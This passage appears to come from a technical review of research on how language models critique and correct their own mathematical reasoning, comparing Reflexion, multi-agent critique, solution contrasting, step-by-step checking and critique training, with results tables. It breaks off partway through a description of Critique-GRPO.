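Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's recovery rate when errors are in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message and 21% of those in its own response has a blind spot of 65%. The test material included GSM8K solutions with planted errors and other mathematical solutions with errors that language models had made.

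The models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself, though *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats the mechanism as an open question.

These results are fairly encouraging for Reflexion, because its reflection step normally puts the failed solution in the prompt and labels it as failed. This is closer to the setting in which Tsui's models did well. Separating the diagnosis from the solution may remove part of the blind spot without using a second model.

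The same paper reports a less encouraging result. Most of its test used errors that the tested model hadn't made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, in mathematical reasoning and factual questions, and showed them to the same models as if they came from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models seem much worse at detecting their own errors than planted ones, wherever the errors appear. Some of a model's own errors probably come from gaps in its knowledge, and Tayal and colleagues argue that internal feedback can't identify information the model lacks. But unlike a model in Reflexion, Tsui's models were not told that the solution was wrong.

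### Reflections on MATH problems

In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) came much closer to testing Reflexion on mathematics. They gave small open models problems from MATH, compared each answer with the key, and told the model only whether it was right. After a failure, the model diagnosed a possible cause, planned a correction and tried once more. The prompt for the second attempt described the reflection as text that "localizes the errors", whether or not it did, which gives a wrong diagnosis more authority than it deserves.

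Li and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen cases and published two of them. In one, the reflection identified the cause of the failure and the second attempt succeeded. In the other, the reflection contained a small error and the model went wrong again. They concluded that even a tiny mistake in a reflection may lead to false reasoning and a wrong answer, and that flawed reflections lead to repeated errors. The second case is direct evidence that this can happen on mathematical problems, but they did not report how many of the 100 cases followed the same pattern, so its frequency is unknown.

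They also had models try again without a reflection, so their accuracy figures allow a broader comparison. The table shows the results on 500 MATH problems, before the models had any training in reflection.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt, no reflection | Second attempt, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 14.4% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3, larger version | 40.8% | 49.6% | 48.6% |
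| Mistral, 7 billion | 9.2% | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| Mistral, 22 billion | 47.4% | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 34.6% | 40.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-2, 27 billion | 38.4% | 43.8% | 45.0% |

Reflection scored lower than retrying for four models and higher for two, and averaged half a point lower. Most of the differences were only two to six problems, but the larger Mistral model solved 17 fewer with reflection. Accuracy should have fallen further if reflections usually entrenched errors, and risen if they usually corrected them. Perhaps some reflections correct a wrong solution while others spoil a retry that would have succeeded, and the two effects roughly cancel.

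Li and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each of the smaller Llama model's reflections was to the attempt that followed. On several reading and common-sense tasks, attempts closer to their reflections were more often right. On MATH, the relationship was absent or slightly negative. We would expect this if many of the diagnoses were wrong, although similarity in meaning is a crude measure of whether the model took the advice.

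Li and colleagues also built a large collection of reflections for training. Of about 106,000 mathematical samples, only 10.77% led to a right answer, compared with about 40% for causal reasoning. The other 89% did not necessarily repeat the original error, because a second attempt can fail in a new way. They also sampled several reflections for each failed solution, so a single problem that was too hard could contribute many failures.

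The clearest sign that a reflection's content matters comes from LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning about short texts. The smaller Llama model scored 30.2% on its first attempt. After a second attempt, it scored 38.8% without a reflection, 36.2% with its own reflection, and 46.2% with a reflection by GPT-4o, a stronger model. However, GPT-4o may have included part of the solution in its reflections, and the experiment wasn't on mathematics.

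Training can also improve a model's diagnosis of its own errors. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on its own reflections that had led to right answers, and its second-attempt score on MATH rose from 16.0% to 23.6%. Accuracy on MATH kept improving a little with further rounds of reflection. The answer key ruled out any fall, but the rise shows that some errors are eventually corrected.

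### Errors that grow from earlier errors

In the price example, correcting the format or rechecking the addition leaves the misconception in place, where it can cause more errors. In *FoE* ("forest of errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the long chains of reasoning models. They linked each error in a chain to the nearest earlier error that appeared to have caused it. This produced a set of trees, each with a root error that had no earlier cause. A language model judged the links, and its decisions matched human experts' in 94% of 500 test pairs.

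They then corrected errors by hand while the model was still writing solutions to a mix of mathematics and science problems. When they corrected a later error but left the one that had caused it, the uncorrected error produced at least one new error within the next 15 steps in 84.2% of cases. In a second experiment, they made two copies of the model's state at the point where a tree had formed, corrected the root in only one, and let both continue. Correcting the root reduced the number of errors in the tree to 0.42 times the number in the uncorrected copy.

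Because the two copies started from the same state, this is good causal evidence that the location of a correction matters. It also explains how a true reflection can still fail. A model may notice that a later line doesn't follow, repair that line, and then produce another bad one from the same false assumption. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would find the false assumption by itself, since the researchers supplied the corrections.

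Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly by inserting prompts that told a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, that its earlier work contained an error. Sometimes the model found and fixed the error. Sometimes it refused to change anything, or made what they call a "fake correction", editing the text but keeping the same faulty logic. The second trial in the price example would count as a fake correction.

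Reasoning models often write several solutions to a problem within one chain, and the results depended heavily on when the prompt arrived. When it arrived during the first solution, 67.1% of responses were real corrections and 32.4% were fake. During later solutions, 64.2% were fake, 31.1% were refusals, and fewer than 5% were real. By the last solution, the model also reflected 62.5% less often than in the first, and its reflections were shallower. This is the closest thing to a measured rise in the miss rate $d_k$, but it concerns later solutions in one chain, not successive Reflexion trials.

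Jiang and colleagues compared the first solution with later ones for five reasoning models on AIME 2025. When the first solution was wrong, the later ones were right in only about 5% to 8% of cases, depending on the model. It was more common for a correct first solution to be followed by a wrong one. Many of the persistent failures may have been on problems the models couldn't solve at all, so the low recovery rate doesn't by itself show that the first error caused the later ones.

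Within a single chain, the model can see the whole faulty solution while it writes the next one. In Reflexion's basic design, a misconception can carry over to the next attempt only through a few sentences of diagnosis. If the loop also shows the model its old solution, the error can carry over from that too.

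## The case for outside critique: several critics and contrasting solutions

When a model rereads its own failed solution, it also rereads the premise that caused the failure. Supporters of outside critique argue that a critic with a different starting point need not accept that premise. The critic could be another model, the same model with different instructions, or a program that checks equations. A second solution, written without seeing the first, can also help expose a faulty premise. If the two solutions give different answers, at least one is wrong, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for the mistake.

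These methods intervene at different points in the process that entrenches an early mistake. Multi-Agent Reflexion (MAR) keeps the first attempt and the binary verdict, but several critics debate the cause of the error before the harness stores a diagnosis. *Self-Contrast* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) intervenes earlier by having the model solve the problem in several ways, so that the review does not start from a single solution. Methods that check each step show where the error is, which a binary verdict does not.

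### Several critics of one failed attempt

Ozer and colleagues first reran two of the 2023 experiments. GPT-3.5 answered 100 difficult HotPotQA questions, with up to five trials each, and GPT-4 wrote the HumanEval programs, with one retry after a reflection. Reflexion raised accuracy from 32% to 44% on HotPotQA and from 81.7% to 89.4% on HumanEval, close to the original 91.0%. The original HotPotQA score they compared theirs with, 51%, came from GPT-4, so their use of a weaker model may explain the shortfall.

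The rerun largely confirmed that Reflexion raises average scores. The evidence against it came from the logs of failed attempts, where Ozer and colleagues noticed two patterns. One was confirmation bias, in which the reflection restated the faulty reasoning, defended it with more faulty reasoning, or proposed superficial edits. The other was mode collapse, in which successive programs repeated the same loop structure and the same off-by-one error. The researchers give examples of both patterns but don't count them. They also blame the use of one model to act, judge and reflect, though on HotPotQA attempts were judged against the known answer.

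Their clearest example is a HumanEval problem with a misleading name, double_the_difference. The function should add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list, so the list 3, 4, −5, 1 should give 9 + 1 = 10. After the first program failed, the model wrote in its reflection that the function should "double the difference of the elements in the list", and it rewrote the whole program accordingly. Reflexion keeps the task in the prompt for every trial, so the model seems to have followed its reflection over a correct statement of the task.

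The reflection introduced a new error instead of preserving the old one, so this isn't strictly entrenchment, but it shows how strongly a stored note can influence later attempts. In mathematics, the equivalent would be a reflection that misstates what the problem asks for.

MAR changes only what happens between a failed trial and the next one. A judge model receives the record of the failed attempt and prompts each critic for a diagnosis. Each critic then generates a response that agrees or disagrees with the others and refines its own diagnosis. If the critics still disagree, the judge starts another round, up to a limit of two, because little new disagreement appeared in the logs after that. The judge merges the debate into a single reflection, and the harness adds it to the Actor's memory.

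Each critic has a persona, a set of instructions for how to reason. The critics differ in how much evidence they demand, how readily they look for other explanations, and how strictly they keep to the required form of answer. On HotPotQA they included a Verifier, a Logician, a Creative and a Skeptic. The Skeptic's instructions are the most relevant to entrenchment, since they include the question "What if the premise is wrong?" For code, the critics had roles such as senior engineer, tester and code reviewer.

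GPT-3.5 played every part, including the Actor and the judge. The results were as follows.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 alone | Reflexion | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 32.0% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| HumanEval | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

MAR's gain over Reflexion on HotPotQA is three questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. Ozer and colleagues think exact-match scoring understated the gain. In one case MAR answered "women's interest magazines" five times and was marked wrong each time because the answer key was "fortnightly women interest magazine". This scoring probably lowered MAR's score, but it was applied to Reflexion too.

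The HumanEval gain is larger, at roughly ten problems, but the comparison may be uneven because MAR had up to three trials per problem and the rerun of Reflexion had two. The two Reflexion scores also come from different models, 89.4% from GPT-4 and 76.4% from GPT-3.5. MAR brought GPT-3.5 about level with a single attempt by GPT-4, but Ozer and colleagues did not test whether the critics would also improve GPT-4.

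MAR also made about three times as many calls to the model as Reflexion, or 300 to 400 per task. Without a comparison to a version of Reflexion that uses as many calls for extra trials or reflections, we can't tell whether the different viewpoints helped or just the extra calls. The argument for using MAR on mathematics is that a wrong diagnosis does similar damage there. That is plausible, but neither benchmark is mathematical, so these experiments didn't test it.

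### Comparing independent solutions

Self-Contrast is older than MAR, but Zhang and colleagues tested it directly on mathematics. They first investigated why reflection fails when the model isn't told whether its answer is right. GPT-3.5 solved the GSM8K problems, reviewed its solutions and revised them. It corrected 48 of its 317 wrong answers but changed 52 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of four.

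To find out why, Zhang and colleagues had the model evaluate each solution several times and classified the feedback by hand.

| Feedback over repeated evaluations | Wrong answers left wrong (269) | Wrong answers corrected (48) | Right answers broken (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and consistent | 0.4% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Mostly false, naming specific errors | 0.8% | 0% | 31.1% |
| Different each time | 45.3% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
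| No revision needed | 53.5% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

These figures only partly fit the case against Reflexion. Failures in which reflection entrenched a misconception through a confident false diagnosis would appear in the second row, which accounts for only about two of the 269 failures. In most of the others, the model either approved its wrong answer or gave feedback that changed from one reading to the next.

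If an answer key showed the model that its solution was wrong, it could not simply approve it. What it would write instead is an open question, and it might well invent an error. The inconsistent feedback is more encouraging, since the model could find the real mistake on another reading. However, Reflexion stores the feedback from a single reading, so a chance remark has some influence on later trials.

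Self-Contrast replaces the question "is this solution right?" with "how do these solutions differ?", which is easier to answer without taking a side. It has three steps:

1. The model writes several prompts for the same problem, each with its own role or style of thinking, and solves the problem under each. It chooses the number itself, most often four.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar solutions and keeps one from each group. The model compares these in pairs and explains where they differ and why.
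3. The model turns the differences into a checklist of things to re-examine, then revises all the solutions until they agree.

On the price problem, a solution that gives 50 and one that gives 48 would apply the second percentage to different prices. The checklist would include working out which price is correct, a step that ordinary reflection might never include.

The table gives the final results on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. The vote chose the most common answer among eight solutions, which took about as many model calls as Self-Contrast (8, compared with an average of 7.8).

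| Benchmark and model | One solution | Self-reflection | Vote | Self-Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 76.6% | 75.8% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 93.9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 52.6% | 49.3% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| SVAMP, GPT-3.5 | 79.8% | 80.5% | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| SVAMP, GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| SVAMP, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 66.0% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 75.3% |

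Self-Contrast did much better than self-reflection with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but the vote, which involves no critique, achieved much of the same gain. With the smallest Llama 2 model, the vote did slightly better than Self-Contrast on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak model has trouble following the instructions for comparing solutions.

There is another reason to be careful about applying the result to Reflexion. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Self-Contrast left 186 wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 269 for self-reflection, and reduced the number of right answers made wrong from 52 to 11. About a third of its advantage therefore came from leaving right answers alone, which a Reflexion loop with an answer key already does perfectly.

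The most informative experiment is small. For each of 200 GSM8K questions, Zhang and colleagues prepared a correct solution, two wrong solutions with similar errors, and a third wrong solution with a different error. They then varied what they showed the model.

| What the model reviewed | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|
| One wrong solution | 70.1% |
| Two wrong solutions with similar errors | 70.9% |
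| Two wrong solutions with different errors | 75.5% |
| A correct solution and a wrong one | 83.6% |

The third row supports the method's central claim. Comparing the two solutions helped even though both were wrong, presumably because each gave reason to doubt an unexamined step in the other. The second row shows the method's limit. When both solutions contained the same mistake, comparing them improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, or one or two questions.

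The method therefore depends mostly on getting different solutions. When Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers to the same prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy peaked at 81.8%, compared with 84.4% when it answered different prompts. Accuracy was lower because the samples were sometimes nearly identical. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports a similar benefit in debates between models, where choosing a more varied set of starting answers improved the results without any training.

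### Checking one step at a time

A critic that reviews a whole solution can still miss a small error in a long derivation. Socratic Self-Refine (SSR) breaks the solution into short questions and answers them again. It needs no answer key or second model. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on competition mathematics.

The model first rewrites its solution as a list of sub-questions $q_1, \dots, q_T$ with sub-answers $a_1, \dots, a_T$. It then answers each sub-question $M$ more times, with the original problem and the earlier steps in the prompt. The confidence in step $t$ is the share of new answers that match the old one:

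$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}(\hat{a}_{t,i} = a_t)$$

The answers were often in forms that a program couldn't compare, so a model rated their agreement from 0 to 5. SSR takes the step with the lowest confidence, replaces its answer with the most common new one, and tells the model that this step should be different. The model then rewrites the whole solution, and the cycle runs up to three times.

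One example problem is to find the distance from the point $(x, y)$ to the origin, given $x + y = 13$ and $xy = 24$. The model's solution factors $x^2 - 13x + 24$ as $(x-3)(x-8)$, which is wrong because 3 and 8 add up to 11, not 13. The new attempts at this step include $(x-4)(x-6)$ and $(x-2)(x-12)$, and the disagreement marks the step as unreliable.

None of those alternatives is right either, because the expression can't be factored with whole numbers. A vote among them would only replace one error with another. The problem can be solved without factoring, since $x^2 + y^2 = 13^2 - 2 \times 24 = 121$, which gives a distance of 11. SSR is better equipped to locate a bad step than to work out what to do instead.

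Its fullest version, SSR-Plan, checks the overall plan before the steps. It also runs ordinary Self-Refine in each round, and checks the individual steps only when Self-Refine finds nothing wrong. The step check targets the overconfident approval that Zhang and colleagues found in more than half of the failures. The results with GPT-5-mini were as follows.

| Benchmark | One solution | Self-Refine | SSR-Plan |
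|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level (681 problems) | 83.0% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.7% | 63.3% | 69.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.0% | 53.7% | 62.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics (915 problems) | 16.2% | 18.6% | 21.5% |

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. The AIME scores are averages over ten runs with GPT-5-mini set to reason only briefly, so it had more mistakes to repair than it would have at full effort.

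The gains were smaller for the strongest and weakest models. With the full GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 29.6%, while Self-Refine lowered it to 26.6%. With the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, SSR-Plan scored 22.3% on AIME 2025, slightly below the 23.0% for a single solution. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that checking every step requires substantially more computation than ordinary refinement.

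They also tested whether the model should see its old solution while it revises. In one version, they cut the solution off at the faulty step, gave the model the corrected step and let it continue. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 62.0% to 42.7%, though it should have risen if old text tends to make a model repeat its mistake. A precise correction seems to work well alongside the solution it corrects, perhaps because most of that solution is still useful.

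SSR's weak point is that it re-solves each step assuming the earlier ones are right, so a valid deduction from a false premise gets full confidence. By contrast, *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking proofs and solutions in advanced mathematics, prompts models to mark as incorrect any step that depends on an earlier error. SSR can catch a false premise only at the step that introduces it, and only if the model sometimes answers that step differently. If the premise is built into the wording of a sub-question, only the plan check can catch it.

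Rewriting an argument before checking it can also expose a hidden premise. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) prompts a model to restate a candidate solution in its own words as a series of self-contained lemmas, small results that it can prove separately. A self-contained lemma must include its assumptions, so an assumption like "the rise and the fall are equal" would at least be written down.

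A program can do some of this checking without a model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes software that picks out each equation as the model writes it and evaluates both sides numerically. If the values differ, the software stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty line, and adds a note that the line is wrong, with the two values. The model has to find the repair itself, and the software interrupts at most three times per problem.

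This raised accuracy on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B, and used 6% to 7% more tokens. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers that contained a detectable error and hardly changed among the rest, which is good evidence that the interruptions caused the gain. However, each correction began with the word "Wait", and Tsui found that this word alone can prompt a model to correct itself. A control that inserted "Wait" without the diagnosis would show how much the equation check added.

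For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the model solved in some but not all of its ordinary runs. Its failures on those problems are mostly slips, which a fresh attempt might also avoid. Elimelech and colleagues say that the software can't detect a misreading, a poor strategy or a mistaken premise behind a correct calculation. In the price example, it would accept 115.20 − 19.20 = 96 because the subtraction is correct.

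### Critics that share the model's biases

MAR uses GPT-3.5 for both the Actor and the critics, so the doubt about debates among copies of one model applies to it too. Tayal and colleagues conclude that multi-agent critique helps only when the models are genuinely diverse.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested whether personas create useful diversity in debates between copies of the same model. Across 23 small models and 100 GSM8K problems, average accuracy was 87.9% for a single agent, 91.2% for a debate without personas, and 88.5% for a debate with the most varied personas they could choose. Three nearly identical personas did even worse, so the harm came from using personas, not from their variety.

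This is evidence against MAR's design, but it isn't decisive. Some of the personas were deliberately strange, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and the agents had to solve the problems in character. MAR's critics have sensible roles and only diagnose an attempt that has already failed.

A better reply to the objection is that critics with the same parameters can still have different text in their context. Tsui's experiment on blind spots showed that whether a model corrects an error depends on where the error appears as well as on the model's knowledge. SSR improved GPT-5-mini's answers using only GPT-5-mini. Since sampling is random, a model that makes a mistake in one solution may also avoid it in the next.

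How well this reply works depends on how often the mistake occurs. If each independent solution contains a given error with probability $p$, all $k$ solutions contain it with probability $p^k$, in which case comparing them won't reveal it. With four solutions, this happens less than 1% of the time for a slip with $p = 0.3$, but 66% of the time for a misconception with $p = 0.9$. If two of the four come from another model that makes the same mistake with probability 0.4, the 66% drops to 13%. Even when the solutions differ, the models still have to identify the right one.

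So copies of one model can be good at catching its slips but poor at catching its misconceptions, which are the errors that Reflexion is supposed to entrench. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 made an unsupported claim of optimality in all ten attempts, so comparing those ten programs would have revealed no disagreement on the point.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide the broadest evidence that a different model makes a better critic. They studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME, and had models judge solutions by themselves, by relatives in the same family, and by models from other families. They measured the benefit as

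$$\text{gain} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{right})$$

Sampling solutions until a verifier accepts one can improve accuracy. For example, suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the verifier shares the solver's blind spots and accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

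The gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of another model family. The gains shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited more than most.

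For recent reasoning models, an extra round of self-checking added almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for older models. This makes the case for an outside critic stronger than it was for GPT-3.5. But the verifiers in this experiment only accepted or rejected answers. In a Reflexion loop with an answer key, the key already identifies wrong answers, so the critic's job is to explain why they are wrong.

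Other results also support using different models, but they don't test the explanations for why it helps either. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models identified correct answers better than a model judging its own candidates, on all seven benchmarks tested. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model, although a simple vote among the same models did slightly better overall than debate.

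Mixing models doesn't guarantee that they will change their positions, however. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) had committees of models discuss 50 survey questions, and members changed position in only about 5% of turns, whether or not they came from the same family. This figure is weak evidence about mathematics, because opinion questions have no right answer to converge on. The paper's advice to give members different information or tools, instead of relying on differences in their behaviour, is more relevant. An independent solution or a calculator's output would provide such information.

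A different model also makes its own mistakes. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that debate could lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones, because models often changed correct answers to match a peer's. An answer key prevents this for a correct final answer, but not for a correct diagnosis of an error. If one critic in MAR spots the false premise and three others blame the arithmetic, the judge still has to pick the correct diagnosis.

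## The case for training models to write and use critiques

A model prompted to criticise a solution has to find the error with whatever skill it picked up in ordinary training. Tsui traced the self-correction blind spot to training examples that rarely show a model correcting itself. Supporters of critique training conclude that developers should supply more such examples, or reward models for critiques that lead to right answers.

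In *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, Yuan and Xie (2025) tested small open models that had not been trained to critique and revise. Each model answered a problem, then commented on the answer and revised it four times, without learning whether any answer was right. Yuan and Xie counted a problem as solved if at least three of the five answers were right, so a model that kept its right answers would score no lower than it did on its first answers. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B got 49.2% on its first answers but 43.2% by the three-of-five measure. On GSM8K, it fell from 83.4% to 67.0%.

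Some training methods produce a critic that can comment on new problems. Others use critiques only to create better training material, and the trained model answers without a critic. Only a critic that is available when the model answers could replace Reflexion's reflection step. Nearly all the methods rely on known answers during training, but none needs them for a new problem.

### Teaching a critic with correct solutions

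Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger open model than GPT-3.5, also tends to approve wrong solutions, a habit they call "rubber-stamping". Their remedy, SCRIT (Self-evolving CRITic), lets the model see a correct solution while it writes practice critiques, then trains it to write the same critiques without one:

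1. Seven models solve a collection of 452,000 problems with known answers. Only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution stay in the set.
2. The critic reads a correct reference solution and lists the main concepts, the critical steps and the likely pitfalls.
3. It checks a different solution one step at a time and stops at the first error.
4. It gives a verdict, names the first wrong step, and rewrites the solution from there.
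5. The same model, now without the reference, checks the rewritten solution. If it finds any error, the software discards the critique.
6. The model trains on 170,000 of the remaining critiques, half of them on right solutions. It sees only the problem and the solution under review.

On the price problem, the reference would show 20% coming off 60 euros. This would lead the critic to check which price the second percentage applies to, and to stop at the step that uses 50.

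The filter in step 5 is meant to catch critiques that approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference. Its weakness is that it relies on the model's unaided judgement, which the training is supposed to improve. It also tilts the training set towards easy problems. About half of the critiques passed overall, but 91.8% passed on GSM8K problems and only 27.1% on olympiad problems.

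Tang and colleagues tested the trained critic on five mathematics benchmarks and three science benchmarks. The table gives the share of problems answered correctly after the critic had reviewed and corrected a solution, averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks. It also includes OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, for comparison.

| Solutions under review | Before training | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
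|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 38.7% | 47.5% | 53.2% |
| Half right, half wrong | 60.6% | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| The model's own | 61.6% | 61.8% | 65.5% |

Training clearly helped the critic correct deliberately wrong solutions, but it hardly changed the results on the model's own solutions. That is discouraging for Reflexion, although the last row includes correct solutions, which a loop with an answer key would never send to the critic.

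The critic also became better at locating errors, in a test that required it to name the first wrong step and supply a valid correction. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong solutions and on right ones, so a critic that approves everything scores zero. SCRIT raised the score from 68.9 to 80.2 on GSM8K solutions, from 50.9 to 60.0 on MATH, and from 25.5 to 32.5 on OlympiadBench. On PRM800K, another collection with errors that people had marked, the score rose by less than a point.

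Much of the improvement came from the reference solutions. Across all eight benchmarks, accuracy after correction rose from 53.0% to 58.3% with SCRIT, but only to 55.1% when the training critiques were written without a reference solution. A third version inserted errors into correct solutions, so that the critic was given the exact error. Accuracy fell to 49.0%, apparently because the inserted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables. A critic trained on such errors may not learn to recognise real misconceptions.

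### Training a solver and a critic together

SCRIT trains a critic to be accurate, while Yuan and Xie's DPSDP (Direct Policy Search by Dynamic Programming) trains one to be useful to a particular solver. In DPSDP, the solver, called the actor, answers and revises, and the critic comments on each answer. Both start as copies of the same small model.

The copies first imitate comments and revisions written by a much larger model. Then they practise on problems with known answers. For each problem, the software records a first answer, a comment and a revision, and samples eight alternatives at each of these points. It scores answers against the key, and scores a comment by what the actor does with it:

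$$Q(\text{comment}) = P(\text{revised answer is right} \mid \text{problem, first answer, comment})$$

The software picks a better and a worse alternative from each set of eight, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. A polite comment gets no reward if it leaves the actor just as wrong.

The actor can still use the critic at answer time, when there is no answer key. In one published example, a regular hexagon is made up of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, and the problem asks for the hexagon's perimeter. The actor multiplied 21 by 6 and answered 126. The critic pointed out that the perimeter consists only of the hexagon's six outer sides, each 7 inches long, and the actor corrected its answer to 42. Rechecking the arithmetic wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the multiplication was correct.

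The table shows results on MATH500 for models built from Ministral-8B, with one answer and four revisions per problem.

| Version | First answer right | At least three of five right | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 53.4% | 58.4% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| DPSDP | 58.2% | 63.2% | 70.0% |
| DPSDP, one model in both roles | 57.0% | 59.6% | 63.8% |
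| DPSDP, critic says only right or wrong | 59.2% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Answer key says only right or wrong | 59.2% | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The last column most closely resembles a Reflexion loop with an answer key. The actor that received written comments solved 70.0% of the problems at least once. An actor trained to revise after a true verdict from the key, with no explanation, solved 65.8%, or 21 fewer problems. The advantage was about two points on OlympiadBench and disappeared on GSM8K. This supports the view that an explanation can help more than a reliable verdict on harder problems. However, written comments also give the actor something new to respond to, so some of the extra solutions may come from more varied attempts rather than correct diagnoses.

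The first round of critique produced most of the improvement. It corrected about 19% of the wrong answers and made about 7% of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of 3.8 points. The next three rounds together added 1.2 points, and six more rounds erased that 1.2-point gain.

Voting among independent answers is a tougher comparison. With five separate first answers, the same trained actor scored 59.2% on MATH500, against 63.2% with revisions, while the two methods were almost level on GSM8K. If Yuan and Xie also applied the three-out-of-five rule to the separate answers, it probably lowered that score more than the score with revisions, because separate answers vary more. Two matching right answers can win an ordinary vote against three different wrong ones, but they fall short of three out of five.

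The experiments also bear on whether seeing earlier attempts does harm. DPSDP normally shows each model only the latest answer. When the models could see the whole exchange, the share of problems solved at least once fell from 70.0% to 67.8% on MATH500, and from 32.9% to 29.5% on OlympiadBench. Entrenched errors would produce this drop, but so would the models' lack of training on long exchanges. Yuan and Xie favour the second explanation.

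The small models needed the larger model's examples. Without the imitation stage, four revisions raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of 5.0. At least in this case, the small models didn't learn to critique from right-or-wrong rewards alone.

### Using critiques to learn from hopeless problems

Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong scores is now a standard way to train reasoning models. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to one problem and scores each 1 or 0. Each solution then gets an advantage, which in its simplest form is the score minus the group's average:

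$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those in solutions with a negative advantage less probable. If one of four solutions is right, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, report three limits of this kind of training. Qwen2.5-7B stopped improving after about 120 training steps, and training it on eight times as many problems made no real difference. The trained model still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. Spontaneous self-reflection also seemed to contribute little. In solutions to problems that the model could solve only after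 training, planning was common and checking or backtracking was rare. That result is only a count of behaviours, so it doesn't prove that the checks were useless. The limits were milder for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, which failed just 3.75% of the questions.

The researchers then gave the models feedback on these persistent failures and let them try again. The table shows the share of questions each model solved at least once after feedback.

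| Feedback on the failed solution | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right answer | 6.9% | 10.7% |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |

Knowing the right answer made little difference, which suggests that the models needed to know where their reasoning had failed. But the critiques sometimes did much more than locate an error. In one example, a sphere touches the base and sides of a cone, its surface area equals the area of the cone's base, and the problem asks for the cosine of the angle at the cone's tip. The model correctly found that the base radius $R$ is twice the sphere's radius $r$, but then used $r = Rh/(h+R)$, where $h$ is the height, and got 0. The $h$ in the denominator should be the slant height, $\sqrt{R^2+h^2}$, which leads to 7/25. GPT-4o's critique identified the bad formula but also outlined the correct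 method and stated the final answer. A model that succeeds after reading this critique may be following a stronger model's solution rather than repairing its own.

Critique-GRPO, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this result, turns such recoveries into training examples:

1. The model writes $n$ solutions to a problem, and a judge scores and critiques each.
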